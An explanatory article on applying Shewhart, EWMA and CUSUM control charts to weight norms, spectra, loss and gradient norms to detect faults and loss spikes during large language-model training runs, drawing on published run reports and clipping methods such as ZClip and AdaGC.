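# Control charts on weight statistics for detecting unexpected changes in large AI training runs

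## What a training run records and how a control chart works

Training a large AI model takes weeks of continuous computation, during which the team mostly watches the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. But because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, the way the model makes its predictions can change without moving the loss much. If the change is a fault or the start of unwanted behaviour, the team may discover it only when they test the finished model, after paying for the whole run.

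Manufacturers use control charts for a similar problem. A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that an engineer sets in advance. A value outside the limits raises an alarm, and somebody looks for a cause. The statistician Walter Shewhart developed the charts in the 1920s, and they are still widely used, according to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Control Charts in Statistical Process Control* (2021). *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003), a chapter of the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the method as comparing "what is happening today with what happened previously". For an AI training run, the measurement could be a weight statistic, a single number computed from the matrices of parameters that make up the model. Weight statistics require little computing and no test questions,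 but it is much less clear that they would change when something goes wrong and stay steady the rest of the time.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) publicly released a small language model, with 1.6 billion parameters, together with its intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Training took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs. The loss on text kept out of training fell from 2.70 after 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.65 after 150 billion and 2.63 after 200 billion. Two families of weight matrices grew from the start of training and stopped growing somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens, but the loss figures don't show when this happened.

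Donaghy and colleagues interpreted the halt as a normal stage of training. The example shows that weights and loss can change at different times, but a matrix that stops growing is not evidence that the model has begun to compute its outputs differently.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of matrix multiplications, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The weights are the entries of those matrices. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. The attention part uses query, key and value matrices to control how much each token draws on earlier tokens and what it takes from them. The feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. Open-1B is tiny by current standards, whereas *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents a model with 375 billion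 parameters in 61 layers. In most of those layers, the feed-forward part consists of 192 "experts", and a router picks eight for each token.

For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Open-1B's loss on the held-out text fell from 6.59 at the first measurement to 2.58 at the end of training, which corresponds to a typical p rising from about one in 730 to about one in thirteen. The training loss is noisier than the held-out loss because every batch contains different text. In the Open-1B run, the training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, rose from 2.56 at 150 billion tokens to 2.66 at 250 billion, while the loss on the fixed held-out set kept falling. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the rise to the mixture of data in the batches. Some variation is therefore normal even in the training loss, the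 most closely watched number in training, and doesn't indicate a problem with the run.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights roughly the other way. The list can have billions of entries, too many to monitor individually, so engineers log the gradient's length as a vector, called the gradient norm. In both of these runs, the software also clipped the gradient, scaling it down to a norm of 1.0 whenever it exceeded that value. For Open-1B, the median norm was 0.129, and clipping affected only 0.16% of steps after the opening phase.

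The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Both teams used AdamW, which keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a small correction that matters only in the first steps, it replaces each weight w by

w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + d · w )

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and d is the weight-decay coefficient. Dividing by √v makes the size of the change nearly independent of the size of the gradient. The term d · w pulls the weight toward zero by a fixed fraction at each step, which at Open-1B's peak settings comes to 0.0045%. That pull accounts for the matrices that stopped growing. The larger the weights, the larger the shrinkage, until it cancels the growth that the gradients produce.

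The learning rate follows a schedule. For Open-1B, it rose for 667 steps (a step is one update of the weights, after one batch of data) and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The K2 Team raised the rate for 4,500 steps and then held it constant. After 210,000 of the 450,000 steps, they changed the mixture of training data and raised the rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps. A team knows about such changes beforehand, but they still affect how fast the weights move.

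Teams save checkpoints mainly so they can resume training after a crash. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues released one for every 100 steps, about 800 in total. Weight statistics computed from saved checkpoints are available only at those intervals, but a team that builds the computation into its training program can record them at every step.

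The random seed is the number from which the software generates every "random" choice in a run, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Open-1B's seed was 42. A different seed gives different values for practically every weight, but usually a very similar loss. Even the same seed does not normally reproduce a run exactly, because computers round after each addition and different hardware adds long sums in different orders. The last digits therefore differ, and the differences spread. Donaghy and colleagues had to write their own arithmetic library to eliminate these differences. In an ordinary run, a given weight therefore has at best a range of expected values at step 50,000, not a single correct one.

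### Numbers computed from a weight matrix

The simplest weight statistic is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a matrix, it is also called the Frobenius norm. If a matrix has first row (3, 0) and second row (4, 5), the squares add up to 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50, so the norm is √50, or about 7.07.

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies. W sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is longer by a factor of √45, or 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is longer by a factor of √5, or 2.24. These are the largest and smallest factors for any direction. They are the singular values of W, s₁ and s₂, and together they form its spectrum. For a matrix of any size, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. In the example, those eigenvalues are 45 and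 5, which add up to 50, the square of the norm. The eigenvalues add up to the square of the norm for every matrix, so the norm measures the total amount of stretching, and the spectrum shows how it is divided among directions.

Two further statistics condense that division into a single number, a sort of count of the directions that matter. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared:

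stable rank = (s₁² + s₂²) / s₁² = 50 / 45 = 1.11

Effective rank is calculated from each singular value's share of their sum. For W, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562, and the effective rank is the exponential of that, 1.75. Some authors use shares of the squared singular values instead. For W, these are 0.9 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 1.38. The difference is large enough that comparing effective ranks from two papers requires checking their definitions first.

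A second matrix shows why anyone would bother with more than the norm. Let V have rows (3, −4) and (4, 3).

| Matrix | L2 norm | Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: (3, 0), (4, 5) | 7.07 | 6.71 and 2.24 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| V: (3, −4), (4, 3) | 7.07 | 5 and 5 | 2 | 2 |

If training turned W into V, the norm would end up the same, but the stable rank would nearly double. Other changes don't affect the spectrum. For example, exchanging the two columns of W leaves every number in its row of the table the same, even though it swaps how the matrix acts on its two inputs.

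Computing the norm takes one pass over the weights, with one multiplication and one addition per entry. Computing singular values requires a matrix decomposition. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is the smaller number, the work grows as m · n², which is at least n times the work for the norm. On paper, this is still manageable for a large model. The 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model has about 33,000 expert matrices of 6,144 by 1,792 entries. By the standard operation counts, computing all their singular values takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, while a single training step of that model takes about 5 × 10¹⁸. The gap would be narrower in practice, because GPUs are far less efficient at decompositions than at plain multiplication, and because a large run often splits a matrix across several machines, so its pieces must be gathered first.

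The stable rank requires only the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and then Wᵀ turns it toward the direction that W stretches most, which gives the largest singular value without computing the others. Effective rank has no such shortcut because it depends on all the singular values.

### Three control charts

NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the basic layout: a centre line at the mean of the process, with an upper and a lower control limit on either side. In the Shewhart chart the limits lie at

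μ ± 3σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation while nothing unusual is going on. One value outside the limits raises the alarm. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the chance of this happening by accident is 0.00135 on each side and 0.0027 in total. NIST describes the customary risk of about two in a thousand as "purely arbitrary"; what it should be depends on how many pointless searches the people in charge will put up with.

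The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes a science project in which Patrick Nolan, aged eleven, recorded when his school bus came each morning. The mean was 18.9 minutes past eight and the standard deviation was 2.8 minutes, which puts the control limits at 10.4 and 27.4 minutes past eight. The bus came after the upper limit on two mornings, and Patrick had noted a broken door opener on one and a new driver on the other. Shewhart called disruptions of this kind assignable causes. Traffic and weather, which make the bus a little early or late on any day, are common causes, and investigating them one morning at a time is wasted effort.

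The standard deviation σ in this example is the average absolute difference between consecutive mornings divided by 1.128, the expected ratio between the two for normal data. The two odd mornings would inflate the ordinary standard deviation of the whole series, which would widen the limits, and those mornings might not be flagged.

The Shewhart rule uses only the latest value. It detects a sudden large jump well but a small, persistent shift poorly, because each value after the shift can lie inside the limits. Training faults can cause small, persistent shifts. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, an error in the low-precision attention code set the gradients of the query branch to zero. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the overall gradient norm began to rise slowly at around 116 billion tokens, without a jump.

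For small shifts, statisticians use charts that combine many past values. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, goes back to a 1959 proposal by Roberts, according to the international standard *Control charts*, which recommends it among other things where production is slow and testing expensive. The chart plots

zᵢ = λ xᵢ + (1 − λ) zᵢ₋₁

where xᵢ is the newest measurement, z starts at μ, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest value has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and so on. Averaging removes much of the scatter, so the limits can be tighter. After the first few samples they settle at

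μ ± L σ √( λ / (2 − λ) )

With the common pairing of λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits are μ ± 0.98σ, about a third as wide as the Shewhart limits.

Machine learning engineers routinely use this average without the limits. AdamW's two running averages have exactly this form. In small experiments for choosing learning rates, the K2 Team smoothed the loss with an EWMA whose half-life was 50 steps, or a λ of about 0.014. Adding a pair of limits with a known rate of false alarms would turn such a smoothed curve into a control chart.

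The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations instead of averaging them. First convert each measurement to standard units, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ. Then keep two running sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

Cᵢ⁺ = max( 0, Cᵢ₋₁⁺ + yᵢ − k )

Cᵢ⁻ = max( 0, Cᵢ₋₁⁻ − yᵢ − k )

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance subtracted at every sample, so the sums keep falling back to zero under ordinary scatter and only a persistent shift makes one of them climb. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the rule k = δ/2 for detecting a shift of size δ. With that choice, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner on average. The usual default is k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

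The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies all three charts to one artificial series of fifteen values. The first seven come from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. From the eighth onward, the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. None of the fifteen values falls outside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. The EWMA chart (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) and the CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) behave as follows around the shift.

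| Sample | Value | EWMA (upper limit about 54.9) | Upper CUSUM (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 50.95 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 52.71 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 54.06 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 55.11, alarm | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 55.23 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 55.61 | 5.91, alarm |

The EWMA raises an alarm on the third sample after the shift. The CUSUM is just below its threshold on the fourth sample and raises an alarm on the fifth. Slightly different noise could easily have reversed the order.

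### Average run length

A fair comparison of charts needs many series, and the standard measure is the average run length, which is the mean number of samples before a chart raises an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and short when there has been a shift. Each chart has a separate average run length for each size of shift.

If the samples on a Shewhart chart are independent, each has the same chance p of falling outside the limits, and the average wait for a value outside them is 1/p samples. With no shift in the mean, p is NIST's figure of 0.0027, so the chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 samples on average. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean, and the lower limit is four below it. The chance of a value outside the limits is then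 0.02275 + 0.00003, and the average wait is about 44 samples.

No such short formula exists for the CUSUM, and software has to solve an integral equation numerically. A rough check is still possible. After a shift of one standard deviation the standardized values average 1, the allowance takes off 0.5, and so the upper sum climbs by about 0.5 per sample. It should reach a threshold of 5 after about ten. The figures in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* agree:

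| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart, 3σ limits | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370.40 | 465.48 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 40.36 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.36 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.57 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The EWMA with these settings performs almost the same as the CUSUM. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of three standard deviations or more, and then by less than one sample, so factories often run it alongside a CUSUM.

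Suppose someone had charted a weight statistic of Open-1B at every published checkpoint, 100 steps apart, and the textbook conditions had held. At the run's median of 28 seconds per step, the Shewhart chart would have taken about 34 hours on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, and the CUSUM about eight hours. Sampling more often would shorten both times if it did not also make neighbouring samples more alike.

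Run lengths vary widely around their average. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 370 has a 24% chance of a false alarm within its first 100 samples, and half of all such charts will have raised one by sample 257.

After stopping a run to correct a problem, engineers want to know quickly whether the correction worked. Lucas and Crosier (1982, reported in the same chapter) start the sums at h/2 instead of zero, which could help. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35, and shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 samples to 430.

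The other refinement detects when a statistic becomes more erratic while its mean stays the same. Hawkins showed in 1981 that the quantity (√|y| − 0.822) / 0.349 is close to normally distributed and rises when the spread of the measurements grows, so an ordinary CUSUM of this quantity can monitor the spread. With k = 0.25 and h = 6, it detects a 32% increase in the standard deviation after about 34 samples on average, compared with about 158 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity with the same false alarm rate.

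### Setting limits, then monitoring

A control chart requires values for μ and σ, which engineers must first estimate. Textbooks divide the use of control charts into two phases. In phase I, engineers compute provisional limits from past data and look for points outside them. If they find a preventable cause for such a point, they remove that point and recompute the limits. In phase II, they freeze the limits and monitor new data.

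*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes the first phase at a maker of electrical coils. The factory had 25 groups of five resistance measurements, which is about the minimum number of groups for this phase. The measurements within group 3 varied far too much, and the records showed that a new supplier had delivered poor material that day. Group 22 was low because an oven had overheated, and group 23 was high because someone had used the wrong die. Group 15 was also high, but nobody found out why. The textbook's advice is to drop that group too, collect more data and start over, possibly many times.

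By the end of phase I, the engineers have control limits and a list of known causes and remedies to consult when an alarm occurs in phase II. For a training run, the phase I data would have to come from an earlier part of the same run or from a reference run, which is another training run, often smaller or with a different seed.

The average run lengths above also depend on assumptions about the data. One is that the measurements scatter around a fixed mean as long as nothing is wrong, but the norms of Open-1B's query and key matrices grew for more than 100 billion tokens during normal training. Another is that the measurements are independent, so a high value now doesn't make a high value next time more likely. The run-length tables in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, come from calculations for independent and identically distributed data, typically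 normal. Two checkpoints 100 steps apart are hardly independent. The tables also describe one chart at a time, while a large model has thousands of matrices.

The assumption that the data follow a normal distribution matters mostly in the far tails, where the control limits are. NIST gives the example of a skewed count that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8. With three-sigma limits, the chance of a false alarm on the upper side is 0.009, rather than the intended value near 0.001.

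The last assumption is that the spread, σ, is known. Engineers have only an estimate of it, and with the usual 25 groups the estimate is too small about half the time. In about one case in ten it is less than 90% of the true value, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Three-sigma limits based on an estimate 10% too low are set at only 2.7 true standard deviations, which for normal data cuts the average time to a false alarm from 370 samples to 144. In 2013 Gandy and Kvaløy proposed resampling the phase I data many times to see how much the estimates vary, then widening the limits until the chart reaches the intended run length with 90% probability. In the textbook's example, with 100 past observations, this raises the EWMA multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. The wider limits make the chart somewhat slower to detect real shifts.

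## The case for watching the loss and the gradient norm

Training software already computes the loss and the gradient at every step, so logging the loss and the gradient norm adds almost no overhead. Both series respond to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps of the training loss above its recent level that can set a large run back by days or weeks. A weight statistic is worth adding only if it shows something that these two series don't.

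Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The team training OPT, another early large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 65-billion-parameter model for which dealing with spikes took 30 extra days and 129.3 megawatt-hours of electricity. Ignoring a spike can be worse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss did not come back down by itself, so the run would not have converged however long it continued.

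Some large runs have hardly any spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the loss of every step after the opening phase and reports a single isolated spike. The developers also logged signals from the optimizer and from individual experts, and used them to fix recurring problems. This suggests that the loss and the gradient norm are not the only useful signals, but the developers still use the loss curve to show that the fixes worked.

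### Spike counts from six models

The most detailed public record of spikes is in *K2-Horizon*, which covers six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. To count spikes in the same way in every run, the team converted each loss value into a robust z-score:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

Here yₜ is the loss at step t, and mₜ is the median loss over a trailing window as long as 1% of the run, which is 11,000 steps for a model trained for 1.1 million. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median, over the same window, of the distance between each step's loss and the rolling median at that step. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

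In the previous section's terms, this is a Shewhart chart with only an upper limit, set at five standard deviations instead of three. Its centre line falls with the loss. A few extreme values barely change a median, so one spike doesn't raise the limit enough to hide the next. In one example from the largest model, the flagship, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z-score of about 15. One standard deviation was therefore about 0.012, and the limit was about 0.95.

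If the losses were independent and normal, a value above five standard deviations would occur once in 3.5 million steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in the flagship's 450,000 steps would be about one in eight. Real batches vary more than that, so some of the smaller episodes may only reflect unusual text.

| Model | Steps | Episodes on kept steps | Episodes on discarded steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
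|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The discarded steps are those the team abandoned by resuming from an earlier checkpoint. In phase 1 of the flagship's training, 69% of spike episodes were in discarded steps and never affected the final model. In phase 2, after the change of data, the share was 35%. A rollback in this table means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The flagship had 40 rollbacks, 35 of which followed a spike episode. The deepest discarded about 141 billion tokens of training.

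The 3.7B model had 225 episodes on kept steps and only one rollback, so a z above 5 is evidently a poor reason to stop a run. Even in the unstable phase 1 of the flagship, half of the episodes on kept steps lasted four steps or fewer, although the median episode peaked at a z of about 17. The episodes that matter are more like the one that began at step 84,114, in which the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the start. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the loss had no excursion over the same steps the second time.

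All of these counts come from an analysis done after the runs. The team scored the discarded stretches against the medians of the trajectory that led to the final model, and nobody knows during training which trajectory that will be.

### The monitor that ran during training

The live monitor was simpler. Every 30 minutes, it read the last 35 minutes of loss values and looked for ten consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it rolled the run back to the last checkpoint before those steps. A looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notified the engineers.

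Requiring ten high values in a row keeps the monitor from reacting to brief spikes. But the thresholds are absolute, so they work only while the normal loss stays the same. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1. With the new data, it started phase 2 at 1.10 and was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. At that level, the looser test would have sent notifications almost continuously, so somebody has to retune the thresholds after such a change. A rolling median adjusts by itself, but during the adjustment a new data mixture and a fault look the same.

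Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The run got through only when the engineers went back to step 196,000, and new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the monitor resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 got the run past that stretch too. The monitor has no rule against such loops. According to the K2 Team, this is deliberate, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself is suspect.

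A resumed run normally receives the same batches again. If that happened here, the data alone can't explain the spikes, because the run from step 196,000 got past the same batches. The checkpoint at step 199,500 must already have contained part of the cause, either in the weights or in the optimizer's running averages, even though the loss was still a normal 0.9. Kumar and colleagues report that the engineers who trained PaLM similarly suspected a rare combination of batch and optimizer state, because replaying a batch that had triggered a spike did not reliably trigger it again. Chance also plays a part. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a spike disappear by resuming with the same seed and data, which they attribute to tiny random differences in how the attention code computes gradients.

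The checkpoint at step 199,500 would be the most interesting one in the run for charting the weights, but the team published no weight statistics for it. The file is probably gone, because the team usually kept only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps.

DeepSeek's engineers also found that rollbacks didn't prevent spikes from recurring when they trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The system described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) responds to a detected spike with a short rollback and a temporary change in how the model assigns tokens to experts. Automatic monitoring of the loss has therefore worked at the largest publicly reported scale. Among the other signals in this section, the same is true only of clipping.

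The K2 Team had developed both the monitor and the z-score for an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. *K2-V2* (2025) explains that the monitor restarts the run only after wide spikes because these had sometimes lowered the model's scores on later tests. Narrow spikes usually correct themselves, and every restart uses extra computation. The vast majority of the earlier model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with only 43% to 67% in the newer runs that kept the learning rate at its peak. The team suspects that the constant learning rate explains the difference, since the 0.9B model, whose rate declined along a cosine curve, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%. The timing of spikes in one run was therefore an unreliable guide to their timing in the next.

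*K2-V2* also describes a weight statistic influencing a live, large-scale run. Late in training, when the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, the team noticed that the norm of all the parameters had almost stopped changing and that the loss had stalled. They suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision, so they held the learning rate at 1% of the peak for the rest of the run. The engineers judged the curve by eye, without control limits or a false alarm rate. Because the loss had stalled too, the case doesn't show that the norm was necessary.

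### How much warning the gradient norm gives

A monitor that tracks the loss can react only once the damage has begun. The gradient norm might give earlier warning, and the K2 Team tested this on the flagship's logs. They modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step using the gradient norm over the preceding steps, while accounting for the time since the last spike and the last restart and the number of recent spikes.

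Only the last ten steps before a spike carried a clear signal. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times in phase 2. Elevations 11 to 100 steps before a spike didn't measurably add to the odds. The team doesn't count even the rise in the last ten steps as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

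Even taken at face value, the signal would make a poor alarm. On the kept steps of phase 1, a spike began about once in 2,500 steps. A rise of three standard deviations in the signal multiplies those odds by 1.9³, or about 7, so the chance of a spike at the next step is about one in 370. Most alarms at that level would be false, and an engineer can do little in ten steps even when the alarm is correct.

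The result may be weak partly because the gradient norm combines all layers into one number. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that before a spike in a small transformer, the running average v of squared gradients shrank steadily for some parameters, by about 0.1% per step. The optimizer divides by √v, so the steps grew until they were too large for the curvature of the loss. In a 187-million-parameter language model, the gradient norm in certain layers fell before the spike. A chart that signals only when the total norm rises would miss this drop.

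The same paper tested a statistic that compares the curvature along the gradient with the largest curvature at which training is stable. It matched all seven spikes in the small transformer. However, the statistic for each step is the lowest of three consecutive values, including the next step's, so it isn't quite a forecast. Curvature also takes much more computation than a norm.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, got much earlier warnings from logs that take little compute to collect, though only in very small models. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and defined a spike as an increase in the loss of at least tenfold. They chose alarm thresholds on half of the runs, allowing about two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and tested them on the other half, which had 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came in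 the 500 updates before a spike.

| Logged series | Statistic | Spikes with a warning | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Roughness (step-to-step variation relative to total variation) | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Loss | Minimum | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Gradient norm | Minimum | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Weight norm | Correlation of successive residuals | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Weight norm | Minimum | 14 of 23 | 3.40 |
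| Size of the weight update | Maximum | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |

A well-chosen statistic of the weight norm did as well as the loss, but it could add nothing to what the loss already detected. The simple level of the weight norm missed nine spikes and gave the most false alarms of these six.

The long warnings probably would not carry over to a large language model. These transformers trained on the same few thousand sums hundreds of times, and their spikes fit a known pattern in that kind of training. At 2.4 false alarms per 10,000 updates, a run as long as the flagship's would also have had about 110 false alarms. If every one led to a rollback, the monitor could easily waste more compute than it saved.

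### Clipping as an automatic response

Software can react within ten steps, even though an engineer can't. The gradient norm is available before the optimizer changes the weights, so a program can shrink a suspicious gradient within the same step. Ordinary clipping already does this with a fixed limit. In training the K2-Horizon flagship, clipping at a limit of 1.0 reduced the gradient on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. But gradient norms change during training, so a fixed limit can miss outliers. If the typical norm has fallen to 0.2, a gradient with a norm of 0.9 is a gross outlier but is still not clipped.

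The method that Kumar and colleagues propose, also named ZClip, replaces the fixed limit with a control chart built from exponentially weighted moving averages:

1. For the first 25 steps, the software only collects gradient norms and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. At every later step, it computes the new norm g and its distance from the mean in standard units, z = (g − μ) / σ.
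3. If z is at most 2.5, the gradient passes unchanged. If z is larger, the software shrinks the gradient until its norm is μ + (2.5² / z) · σ.
4. It updates μ and σ² as moving averages in which the newest value has a weight of 3%. If it has shrunk the gradient, it uses the smaller norm.

If μ is 0.20 and σ is 0.02, a gradient norm of 0.26 has a z of 3, and the software reduces it to about 0.242. A norm of 0.40 has a z of 10 and comes down to about 0.213. More extreme outliers end up closer to the mean. Step 4 is a compromise, because including the full value of a spike would inflate the limits, and leaving spikes out would make the limits too tight over time.

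ZClip is a Shewhart chart with a moving centre line, not an EWMA chart, because it uses moving averages to set its limits but tests only the latest value. With a weight of 3% on each new value, past values lose half their influence after 23 steps, so the limits move with a slow drift.

For independent normal data, z would exceed 2.5 by chance about once in 160 steps. That would be too many alarms to investigate, but the threshold can be low because each alarm only makes the update slightly smaller, which does little harm. The normality assumption is doubtful, however. Kumar and colleagues' tests rejected it for a stretch of steps early in training, and for a later stretch the p-value was 0.0508, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

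A one-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens had 12 loss spikes without clipping, six with a fixed limit of 1.0 on the gradient norm, and none with ZClip. The final test loss was 2.18 with ZClip and 2.33 with the fixed limit. AutoClip, an older method that sets the limit at a percentile of all past gradient norms, also had no spikes and reached a loss of 2.20. At three times the learning rate, training failed with the fixed limit but worked with ZClip, and at five times the rate it failed with both. At the lowest learning rate tested, the training loss was 2.46 with both the fixed limit and ZClip, so ZClip helped mostly when training was already close to unstable.

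The AdaGC method of Wang and colleagues applies the same idea to each weight matrix separately, because a spike may start in one matrix and hardly affect the total norm. For each matrix, it keeps a moving average of the gradient norm, giving the newest value a weight of 1%, and shrinks any gradient whose norm is more than 1.04 times that average. For the first 100 steps, it uses a fixed global limit instead. The moving-average rule doesn't use a standard deviation, so the limit is 4% above the average whether the matrix's norms are steady or erratic. It therefore has no designed false alarm rate, and it serves more to limit gradients than to flag unusual ones.

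When training a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 19,000 steps, Wang and colleagues counted 54 loss values at least ten standard deviations from the recent average with a fixed global limit, eight with ZClip and one with AdaGC. Fewer spikes didn't always mean a better model. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests without worked examples was 48.42% with both the fixed limit and ZClip, and 50.37% with AdaGC.

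Both methods assume that trouble shows up as a sudden outlier, but Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that don't. In the first, small rounding errors in low-precision attention code can add up over many steps and shift the gradients so gradually that the moving average follows them. The slow rise of the gradient norm in the earlier attempt at Open-1B looks like this kind of failure. In the second, a silent bug, such as a wrong setting or data lost between machines, makes the software train the wrong thing while the gradients can look statistically normal.

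### Benchmark scores that fell without a loss spike

The strongest evidence against relying on the loss comes from *K2-Horizon* itself. After pre-training, the 3.7B model went through several stages of mid-training on more carefully selected data. At step 20,000 of the first stage, its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was about 28 percentage points lower than before, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, was about 15 points lower. There was no corresponding loss spike. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The flagship had similar but milder drops on a set of reasoning tasks and a set of short programming tasks in its last stage of mid-training, also without a noticeable change in the loss.

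The average loss rises sharply when a few tokens have enormous errors. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the height of fast spikes, and leaving out as few as 0.2% of tokens removed the major ones. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average, about 16 times the flagship's ordinary variation of 0.012. But if a skill matters for one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens doubles from 1 to 2, the average rises by only 0.001, far too little to cross a limit at five standard deviations.

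So a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that a model performs steadily on particular tasks. The team didn't examine the 3.7B model's weights, so it's unclear whether the model had changed internally in any important way. The team also gives no cause for the drop. The model may have temporarily lost the ability to solve the problems, it may have started writing its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, or the evaluation may have been faulty. At step 20,000 the learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak, and at such rates quality can vary a good deal between checkpoints.

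The recovery supports current practice. If a weight chart had raised an alarm at step 20,000 and the team had rolled back, they would have discarded training to fix a problem that went away on its own. The team could also see the drop in the regularly scheduled benchmarks, without monitoring the weights. A lasting change of the same size would be a much stronger argument for additional monitoring, but *K2-Horizon* reports none.

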